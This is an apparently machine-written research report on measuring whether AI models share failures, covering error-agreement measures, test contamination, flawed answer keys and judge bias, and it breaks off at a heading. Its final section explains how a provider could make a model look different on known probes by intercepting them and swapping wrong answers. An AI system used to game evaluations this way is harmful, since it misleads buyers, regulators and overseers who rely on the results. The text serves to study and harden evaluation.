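# Testing whether AI models fail differently with secret and regularly replaced probes

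## What a diversity claim says and how it is measured

A diversity claim is a statement that two or more AI models fail on sufficiently different inputs, or in sufficiently different ways. Buyers, regulators and system designers rely on such claims, often without stating them, whenever they use several models for a job that one could do. Most of the evidence concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. The organisations that build the strongest language models draw on overlapping text and compare their products on the same published tests, so we can't assume that those products fail independently without measuring it. The measurement is awkward because a model's builder may know the test questions in advance, or may profit from looking different from its rivals.

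### Why anyone uses several models

The simplest arrangement is a backup, where a second model takes over when someone notices that the first has failed. How much this helps depends on the second model's accuracy on the inputs the first model got wrong. The second model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this.

Voting has a longer history, beginning with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. If versions fail rarely and independently, the chance of a majority failing at once falls exponentially as designers add versions. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-interception program without talking to each other, and found significantly more joint failures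 than independence predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. On a million random inputs, two or more of its 48 programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed 387 times and the average trio 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

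A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This does not contradict the programming result, because Ron and colleagues compared trios with the average program. A vote may still help a designer who cannot tell which model is best, even when that model alone would be more accurate.

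Designers also use one model, called a judge, to grade another model's answers or monitor its actions. A judge that shares the other model's misconception will approve the resulting mistake, and so will a whole panel of judges if they all share it.

### Why different brand names do not settle the matter

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges from three competing companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs from a public dataset. The judges chose correctly about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The researchers then added three of Google's Gemini models to see how much the company matters. The mean error correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies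 and 0.40 among the Gemini models.

A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. For $n$ judges with average error correlation $\bar\rho$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The three judges from three companies have an effective number of 1.4. Hossain and colleagues made a bank of ten judges from five freely downloadable models with two prompting styles each, and its effective number is 3.5. The effective number measures how much averaging over the judges steadies an estimate, but it does not predict how accurate their majority vote will be. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, yet the mixed bank of eleven voted correctly on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three-company bank. A buyer can always increase diversity by adding bad models, so a diversity claim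 means little unless the accuracies are reported too.

Other panels give similar figures. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families are equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 visual question-answering models from eight families and found them equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. Errors correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, so models from different families shared fewer failures but still had many in common.

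*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of the effects of changing the model and changing the vendor. Two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Replacing one copy with a different model lowered the association between failures in all six comparisons, and also changing the vendor produced no further reduction that the study could detect. The study may have missed a small vendor effect, but its results don't justify using vendor names in place of measuring whether models fail together.

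*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites the engineering standard IEEE 1012, which defines an independent reviewer as one with technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Two organisations can meet this definition and still license the same model, adapt the same base model or train on the same public text, which is why company boundaries are a poor guide to whether models fail differently. The paper concludes that independence has to be measured on the pair of models.

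### Probes and who gets to see them

The evaluator is the party that holds the questions, puts them to the models and reports the result. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells a model and uses it to answer the evaluator's questions. A probe is one question or task that the evaluator gives to several models to compare their answers, and the probe pool is the full set of probes from which the evaluator draws each test. A shared failure is a probe that two or more models get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer, it is an identical shared failure.

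This kind of comparison needs only the models' answers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call it functional similarity and distinguish it from representational similarity, which compares activity inside the models. Many functional measures need no access to a model's internals, so an outsider can use them to test a commercial product. The result applies only to the kinds of inputs tested, since two models can behave alike on tax questions and quite differently on medical ones. Models can also reach the same outputs through different internal processes.

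A held-out probe is one that was not used to train or tune the models it tests. A secret probe is a held-out probe whose content the evaluator hides from providers. A published question can also be held out, but only as long as every provider excludes it from training data, which outsiders can rarely check.

Contamination is the presence of probes, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because a provider that collects text from the web will also collect published tests. Gaming is changing a model or its answers to raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The motive on an accuracy test is to make the model look more capable, whereas on a diversity test a provider may want its model to look different from others. The provider could do this by altering the model's answers to probes it recognises, without changing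 how the model fails in ordinary use.

A usable diversity claim has to name the models, the kind of input, the measure and the threshold. The statement "We use two vendors" describes only purchasing and gives none of these details. An evaluator can test a claim such as "Models A and B, on insurance claims like these, fail together at most twice as often as independent models of the same accuracy would."

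### Three measures

Error agreement is the simplest measure. Of the probes that both models get wrong, it is the share on which they give the same wrong answer:

$$\text{error agreement} = \frac{\text{probes with the same wrong answer}}{\text{probes that both get wrong}}.$$

If a question has $k$ options and wrong models choose among the wrong options at random, the expected value is $1/(k-1)$, or $1/3$ for four options.

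Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives and looks at whether the models fail on the same probes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image-recognition networks with people. The starting point is the observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of probes on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two accurate models will have a high overlap whatever they do, simply because both are usually right. So the measure subtracts the overlap expected from two independent models with the same accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$:

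$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Zero means as much overlap as chance would give, a positive value means more overlap, and a negative value means the models tend to fail on different probes. A null model is an assumption about how independent models would behave, like the one used to calculate $c_{\text{exp}}$.

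CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, combines the two ideas. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed it because error consistency has a blind spot: two models that are always wrong, in different ways, get a perfect similarity score of 1. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, where those are available. For a set $D$ of multiple-choice questions, where question $x$ has $|O(x)|$ options,

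$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_i p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i),$$

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}.$$

Here $p_1(o_i)$ is the probability model 1 assigns to option $i$, and $\bar p_1$ is the average probability it assigns to the correct option. CAPA is then $(c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c^p_{\text{exp}})$, the same form as before. An evaluator who sees only the chosen answers assigns probability 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the rest. With these 0-or-1 probabilities and only two options, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

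For example, two models might answer the same 1,000 four-option probes and each get 100 wrong. There are 50 probes that both get wrong, and on 40 of those they give the same wrong answer.

- Error agreement is $40/50 = 0.80$, against $1/3$ by chance.
- Both are right on 850 probes and both wrong on 50, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.90$. Independent models would give $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Error consistency is $0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$.
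- For CAPA with hard answers, the models agree on $850 + 40$ probes, so the observed agreement is 0.89. The expected agreement is $0.81 + 0.01/3 \approx 0.813$, and CAPA is about 0.41.

Independent models would have failed together on only 10 probes. The number of shared failures is what matters if the second model is a backup for the first. Here the second model succeeds on 50 of the 100 probes the first one fails, while an independent model would succeed on 90.

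The next table keeps both models at 100 errors and varies the rest.

| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Error agreement | Error consistency | CAPA, hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Large overlap, wrong answers near chance | 50 | 17 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Overlap at chance, wrong answers identical | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| No shared failures | 0 | 0 | undefined | −0.11 | −0.07 |

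The third pair would look very bad on error agreement alone, although its models rarely fail together. A provider could quote whichever column makes its models look more diverse. The last row shows that two models with 90% accuracy cannot score much below zero even if they never fail together, so it would be unreasonable to expect a strongly negative score as proof of diversity.

The probabilistic version of CAPA can give a low score even to identical models. If two identical models each put probability 0.9 on the right option and 0.1 on the same wrong option for every four-option probe, the formula gives about 0.04. This happens because the measure treats each answer as a random draw, and two draws from the same uncertain model often differ. Scores from probabilities are therefore not comparable with scores from hard answers, and a low probabilistic CAPA does not show that two models differ.

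All these baselines assume that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. This is often false, because test writers include tempting ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) replaces this assumption with an estimate, for each question, of how often other models' wrong answers coincide. Its raw score divides identical errors by all cases in which at least one model is wrong, which would give the pair in the example $40/150 \approx 0.27$. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that apparent excess agreement can nearly vanish under a different null model.

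### What two large studies found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurement of error agreement. It uses models' stored answers from two public leaderboards: HuggingFace's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. Both use multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU family. Chance agreement is 0.127 on HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, and 1/3 on HELM, where they have four. Mean error agreement was 0.42 on HuggingFace and 0.60 on HELM. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

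Kim and colleagues then asked which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added 0.066 and sharing a base architecture added 0.076. On HELM, where architecture was often unknown, sharing a company added only 0.022. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement was about 0.135 higher, roughly six times the effect of a shared company. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added about 0.05. The errors of the best models from two rival companies may therefore agree more than those of two mediocre models from a single company. The regressions explain 34% and 61% of the variation, so many pairs don't fit the pattern.

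One pair departs sharply from it. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. They differed on about four questions out of 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the models. A common origin would fit the figure, but matching answers cannot establish one. Either way, a buyer who chose these two for diversity because they came from different companies would have got almost none, and could have found the overlap in data already on a public leaderboard.

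Goel and colleagues tested whether more capable models make more similar mistakes, using CAPA, which already subtracts the agreement that comes from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. On two public question sets, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate groups had more similar mistakes. This trend was steeper for models with extra training to follow instructions. Similarity was nearly flat across levels of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This is evidence against the explanation that strong models err alike because they get only the hardest questions wrong, where all models tend to make the same mistakes. Error consistency also rose with capability, but a measure of distance between the models' probability distributions showed no clear trend, so the result depends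 somewhat on how similarity is defined.

Goel and colleagues also ran a small test of architecture, using Falcon3 models of two designs, Mamba and the usual transformer. They read the results as a sign that design matters less than training data and tuning. But among the instruction-trained versions, the two Falcon3 models had a CAPA of 0.11 with each other. Against models from Meta and Mistral, the Mamba model scored only 0.06 to 0.07, while the transformer scored 0.16 to 0.17. The different design may therefore have made the Mamba model's errors less similar to those of other models, but the test included too few models to settle this.

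Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models' answers overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues ran nine judges over 39 models and found that they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

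The models in both studies are now old, but the 2026 judges that Hossain and colleagues tested show no sign that the problem went away. The more serious limitation is that every multiple-choice result in both studies comes from public questions, which any provider could have had in its training data, by accident or on purpose. The scores therefore reflect both how alike the models are and how alike their exposure to the test was, and neither design separates the two. Kim and colleagues also ran one newer task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, departures from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. The résumés and job advertisements were newly paired, but they came from public collections, and the human ratings are a matter of judgement.

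### Has anyone tested diversity on secret probes?

As of December 2026, no evaluator appears to run a standing diversity test on secret probes with published rules for what counts as different enough. The closest thing is a by-product of Toloka Arena, an accuracy leaderboard run by the data company Toloka. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, by the leaderboard's creator, de la Gueronniere (2026), describes 18 models working through about 1,000 unpublished office tasks, such as processing a refund or rebooking a flight. A program checks each field of the final database against an expert's answer.

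When two strong models from different companies failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error (the same wrong value in the same field) 74% of the time. For the same two models on two unrelated tasks from the same line of business, the figure was 32%. Their most common errors matched 49% of the time on the same task and 18% on unrelated tasks. This is direct evidence that models share failures on questions that never appeared online, so contamination is unlikely to explain all of the agreement on public tests. However, a confusing task can lead every model to make the same error, and comparing with unrelated tasks doesn't remove that effect from the 74%.

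A bigger problem is that the answer key may contain errors. An internal audit flagged 187 tasks on which 12 or more models agreed with each other and disagreed with the expert. The models may share a misconception, or the expert may have been wrong. De la Gueronniere kept these tasks and argues that the shared-error figures do not depend on which tasks count. That is hard to accept, because when the key is wrong, any two models that answer correctly are counted as making the same error. Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot read the disputed questions and have to rely on Toloka's account. The analysis code is available only on request.

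In the same post, the company also offers AI labs the catalogue of errors common to the leading models as training targets, which works against keeping the probes secret. A lab that trained on those targets might well improve its models, but the tasks behind them would no longer be held-out probes for its next model.

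## What exposure of test questions does to measured similarity

Language models learn from text that contains many published test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a collection of web text for training language models, and flagged 27.7% of MMLU questions and 16.2% of MMLU-Pro questions as contaminated. Kim et al. and Goel et al. took most of their multiple-choice questions from this family of tests.

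A public test can mislead an evaluator in three ways. Models may have memorised its answers. Developers may have kept whichever version of a model scored best on it, a form of overfitting that can occur even if no question enters the training data. The answer key may also contain mistakes, which a model can memorise as easily as correct answers.

The table starts with the previous section's example of two models that each get 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong. It shows what a test would record under each of these problems, and which way the similarity score would move.

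| What happened | Errors, A and B | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Error agreement | Error consistency | CAPA, hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: fresh questions, correct key | 100, 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Both memorise the same random half of the answers | 50, 50 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Only A memorises a random half | 50, 100 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
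| Both memorise the answers to 40 of their 50 shared failures | 60, 60 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Overfitting independently removes a random fifth of each model's errors | 80, 80 | 32 | 26 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| The key is wrong on 20 probes that both answer correctly | 120, 120 | 70 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

### Memorised correct answers

Memorising correct answers can only reduce the number of shared failures an evaluator counts. When both models memorise the same half of the test, the evaluator counts 25 shared failures instead of 50, even though the models still fail together just as often on questions they haven't seen. The chance-adjusted scores hardly change. But the ratio of shared failures to the number expected by chance rises from five on fresh questions to ten, because independent models with 50 errors each would share only 2.5 failures.

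When only one of two models has seen the test questions, their failures look less similar than they are. Suppose model B fails 100 questions and model A, which has memorised some of the answers, gets 75 of them right. A looks like a good backup for B, but it would get only 50 right out of 100 fresh questions that B fails. The distortion is largest when the memorised answers are to questions that both models would otherwise get wrong. This could easily happen, since people like to discuss tricky questions online.

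Exposure can raise or lower measured similarity, depending on whether the models share it. To measure exposure to GSM8k, a public mathematics test, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, named GSM1k, to match the old ones. Other people who tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five were right 22% of the time, just above the 20% expected by chance. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

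Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the fresh copy of GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little sign of overfitting. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8k's exact text tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests they had partly memorised it.

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, so any effect on similarity has to be inferred from their result. They suspected that the strongest models might also have seen the old problems but could solve new ones anyway. If so, exposure changed little for those models, because memorising an answer changes a result only when the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. Exposure therefore matters more on tests that are hard for the models being compared.

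In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' answers to original and reworded versions of the same questions on four public tests. They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models' advantage on the original wording was about 19 percentage points larger than that of a model without such training. Among 47 publicly released models, the typical advantage was zero, and rankings on the two versions correlated at 0.997. The largest exception was a Qwen model, with a 16-point advantage on GSM8k.

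Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination is mostly uniform, so it raises scores without reordering models. This matters little for leaderboard rankings, but uniform contamination can still hide half of the failures that two models share. The method treats an ordinary Llama-2 model as uncontaminated, so it would miss any exposure that Llama-2 had in common with the other models. The models date from roughly 2023 and 2024.

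Exposure differs much more between models when the questions concern recent events, because each model's training data stops at a different date, called its cutoff. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate probabilities for 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Eleven models had cutoffs late enough to cover some of the outcomes, and all eleven were more accurate on those questions, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The models' ranking on the original 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with their ranking on 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. A diversity test on the older questions would have compared models that might know an outcome with models that could not, so much of the measured difference could disappear on new questions.

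### Wrong answer keys

When the answer key is wrong and two models are right, the question counts as an identical shared failure. A few such questions can greatly inflate error agreement. For example, if two models fail independently, each with 100 errors on 1,000 questions, they fail together on 10 and give the same wrong answer on about 3 of those, so error agreement is about 0.33. If the key is wrong on 20 questions that both models answer correctly, the recorded shared failures rise to 30, about 23 of them identical, and error agreement rises to 0.78. Error consistency rises only from 0 to 0.15, so it is the safer measure if an evaluator doubts the key.

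Mistakes in the answer key affect strong models more, because when a model makes few real errors, a larger share of its recorded errors are correct answers marked wrong. This could partly explain the finding that accurate models agree more in their errors. CAPA doesn't remove this effect, because its adjustment for accuracy assumes that the key is right.

If both models have memorised the same wrong published answer, a test with that answer in its key marks them both correct and hides an identical failure. Correcting the key reveals the failure and can raise measured similarity. If the models knew the right answer, correcting the key can instead lower measured similarity.

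When every model gets a question wrong, the answer key is worth checking. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 of its models missed. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, whose key gives B although all four models answered D. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the four models share a misconception or the key is wrong.

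SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, had both flawed marking and contamination. OpenAI published it in 2024 after experts screened the tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests, rather than an answer key, to check whether a model's code works. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected working solutions because they required particular implementation details. One test, for example, required a function with a specific name that the task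 description never gave. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

The 59.4% rate of flawed tasks doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. It still implies about 82 flawed tasks, at least 16% of the 500. That is a serious problem for a diversity test, because it counts failures. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 unsolved tasks, so many of the failures that leading models shared on this test may have come from not guessing an unstated requirement.

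OpenAI also had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks, in conversations of 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the description. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized, so we can't tell from the audit whether the models were equally exposed.

Memory can also help a model pass flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from a later release of the software. A second model without that knowledge would probably fail the task, and an evaluator would then record a difference between the two models unrelated to their coding ability.

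### Repeated use of one test

Developers can also overfit a test without training on its questions. If they try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, some of that version's success will be luck on those questions. Lucky answers hide some of its failures, as memorised answers do. In the table's example, error consistency falls from 0.44 to 0.35 when each model loses a fifth of its recorded failures by chance.

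In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why this effect had been smaller than theory allows. They studied 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a test of 50,000 pictures that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Other researchers had built a new version of the test and found that models that did better on the old version also did better on the new one. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to an error consistency of roughly 0.6.

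Similarity helps because similar models get lucky on the same questions. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which two equally accurate models are both right or both wrong. On a random test of $n$ questions, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{n}}.$$

For ImageNet, this is 0.17 percentage points at the observed similarity and 0.28 points under independence. A hundred near-copies of a model therefore give a developer far fewer than a hundred separate chances at a lucky score.

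Mania and colleagues turned this into a guarantee for $k$ models that a developer fixes before looking at the test. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no model's measured error differs from its true error by more than the larger of two amounts,

$$m_1 = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\ln\tfrac{4N_\eta}{\delta}} \quad\text{and}\quad m_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac{32}{n}\,(1-\eta)\ln\tfrac{4k}{\delta}}.$$

Here $N_\eta$ is the smallest number of reference models needed to cover the whole collection. A tested model is covered if its accuracy lies between those of two references and its results, right or wrong, match both of theirs on at least a share $\eta$ of inputs. The bound holds for $\eta$ up to a limit somewhat below 1. If the models are alike, a few references cover all of them at a high $\eta$, so the number of models tried matters much less.

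According to a standard calculation, developers can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%, provided they don't use earlier scores to choose the next model. Taking the models' similarity into account allows about four times as many. In practice, developers do use earlier scores this way, which weakens the guarantee, although similarity can help in that case too.

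This protection would probably weaken if buyers or regulators rewarded providers for differing from each other. As models become less alike, $N_\eta$ approaches $k$ and the extra margin disappears, leaving only the ordinary limits on repeated testing. However, a reward for differing from rivals gives a provider no particular reason to make its own successive versions differ from one another. Those versions would probably still share most of their training, so the provider would gain little by chance from choosing among them.

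The incentive becomes more worrying when the provider sees its diversity score and can try again. Near-copies of one model will all overlap with a rival to about the same extent, so the provider gains most by trying widely different versions, and similarity offers no protection against those. A diversity test may also have only a thousand probes, so it can withstand far fewer repeated attempts than ImageNet with its 50,000 images. No one seems to have measured these effects. The classifiers that Mania and colleagues studied came from researchers competing on accuracy, and their theory doesn't address deliberate manipulation of the answers.

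### Are correlated errors only a product of exposure?

Leaked correct answers can't explain why models give the same wrong answers, but training on text that contains the same mistakes might. The obvious test is whether errors still correlate on questions that couldn't have been in any model's training data.

Forecasting looks like a good way to test the effect of exposure, since nobody can memorise an outcome that hasn't happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.771. After Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen, the correlation was 0.781. This is weaker evidence that leaks don't matter than it seems.

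The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, and Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025, so the training data could have contained many of the outcomes. The filter removed a question only if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence. It kept questions whose outcomes only one or two models remembered, and this uneven exposure makes models look different.

Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't help. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts for events before and after the models' cutoffs. The models' average squared error was 0.11 on the earlier events, where they had to pretend not to know the outcome, and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters scored 0.23 and 0.24, respectively. Each model's error jumped at its own cutoff, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a change in difficulty can't explain the jump.

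The correlation that Spiro reports also has a high baseline, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), and both models' errors include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters guess independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on questions of which half turn out "yes". The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of guesses has a variance of 0.0625, so their errors correlate at $0.25/(0.25+0.0625) = 0.80$. The real models did better than guessing, so this isn't the right null model for them, but it shows that a correlation of 0.77 is little evidence of shared misjudgement on its own.

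Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, come closest to comparing the same models on exposed and fresh questions. They tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. About half resolved by the end of 2024, before the Claude models' cutoffs, and the rest resolved on or after 30 June 2025. The table shows how strongly the models' squared errors correlated.

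| Pairs of models | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One Claude, one Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The correlation rose on the newer questions, but it should have fallen if exposure had created it. The pattern across pairs is also consistent with exposure having hidden similarity. According to the paper, the Qwen models' training ended before any of the questions resolved, and the correlation between the two Qwen models barely changed. Claude models could have known the older outcomes while Qwen models could not, which would make the two families look more different on the older questions than they really are.

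Other features of the data fit this reading less well. The Claude models' forecasts were slightly less accurate on the older questions, which would be surprising if they remembered the outcomes. Li and colleagues suggest that the models hedge more on events they know nothing about. Two models that both forecast close to the overall frequency of "yes" will have nearly identical squared errors. Exposure also can't be ruled out for all the newer questions, because three of the four Claude models have cutoffs in July 2025 or later. The study is stronger evidence that exposure is not the main cause of correlated errors than it is of how large the hidden similarity is.

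Newly written questions avoid some of these problems. The 87% agreement on wrong options in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* comes from 305 multiple-choice questions. Of the 1,084 questions originally submitted in all formats, law students wrote 415 in workshops between November 2025 and March 2026. Students working alone and the project's lawyers wrote the rest, which the paper doesn't date. Most of the exact wording was probably new to most of the 15 models. However, the researchers didn't test for leaks, and the statutes and rulings behind the questions are public.

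The paper doesn't give the baseline needed to interpret the 87%. Two models guessing randomly among three wrong options would match a third of the time. But if the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random guessing would give 67% when two models fail and 63% when three do. A baseline that accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others, like the one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, would probably be even higher.

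Some of the hardest Colombian questions were flawed. Two of the ten hardest were about a document that the models never received, and one had the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". Others seem to show real shared failures. In two cases the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more concrete option. Such flaws can't explain most of the errors unless they also affect many easier questions, because the 27 questions that at most three models got right account for only about 30% of all wrong answers, a figure calculated from the published accuracies.

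*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines exposure through the models' training cutoffs. Seven models from different providers scored the text of company conference calls, and the gap between two models' cutoffs had a correlation of 0.00 with how well their scores agreed, across 21 pairs. This scoring task may have no wrong answers, so applying the result to shared failures requires an inference. The unpublished office tasks that de la Gueronniere described remain the most direct evidence that models make the same errors on questions they haven't seen, despite the doubts about their answer key.

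### The same models on public and private questions

None of these studies measures how much exposure changes a similarity score. To measure that, an evaluator would compute the same models' error consistency on public questions and on private questions of the same kind, then compare the two. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this comparison.

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) could be used to test whether exposing questions changes the measured similarity between models. It contains 820 problems written by experts, of which 615 are now public and 205 remain private. Patel and colleagues tested the current models while all 820 were private, so those results can show how much the two sets differ before any exposure. An evaluator could then test models trained after the release. If their similarity changed on the public problems but not on the private ones, exposure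 would be the likely cause.

A rougher version needs no new testing. The data that Xiao and Cheng used record whether each of the 47 models was right or wrong on original, reworded and newly written versions of four public tests, which is all the information needed to calculate error consistency. Xiao and Cheng used the data for other purposes, such as measuring accuracy gaps and comparing rankings.

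## How a provider can make similar models look different on known probes

A provider that wants its model to look different from a rival's can change the model's answers, writing style or internal activations, or try several versions and publish the most favourable result.

### What the provider has to know

A provider that wants to look different from a rival on a set of probes needs the probes and the rival's answers. If the rival sells access to its model, the provider can easily get the answers by asking it the same questions. For some public tests the provider doesn't need to ask, because the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used store every model's answer to every question. A rival's answers may vary between attempts, so a careful provider would ask each question several times and start again whenever the rival released a new version.

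An answer key also helps a provider make its model look different without losing accuracy. In the running example, the two models give the same answer to 890 of the 1,000 questions, and only 40 of those answers are wrong. A provider that can't tell which 40 are wrong will lose accuracy every time it changes a correct answer. Public tests usually come with a key. Without one, the provider could change only the answers its model is least sure of and accept some loss of accuracy.

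The provider then has to make its service give the chosen answers. It could train the model on them, though this might also change the model's behaviour on other questions. Because the provider runs the service that the evaluator queries, it could instead put a small program in front of the model that recognises known probes and returns stored answers. Every other question would reach the model as before.

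Making similar models look different is easier than faking accuracy, because it doesn't require correct answers. When a provider's model gives the same wrong answer as a rival, the provider only has to switch it to another wrong answer, and a four-option question has two others. If several rivals give that same wrong answer, the one switch makes the model differ from all of them on that question.

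Swapping one wrong answer for another is also harder to notice than memorising correct answers. Memorised correct answers make a model more accurate on old questions than on fresh ones, which is how Zhang and colleagues found overfitting to GSM8k. Swapping wrong answers does not change accuracy, so the same comparison would not reveal it.

### Edits to the 1,000-probe example

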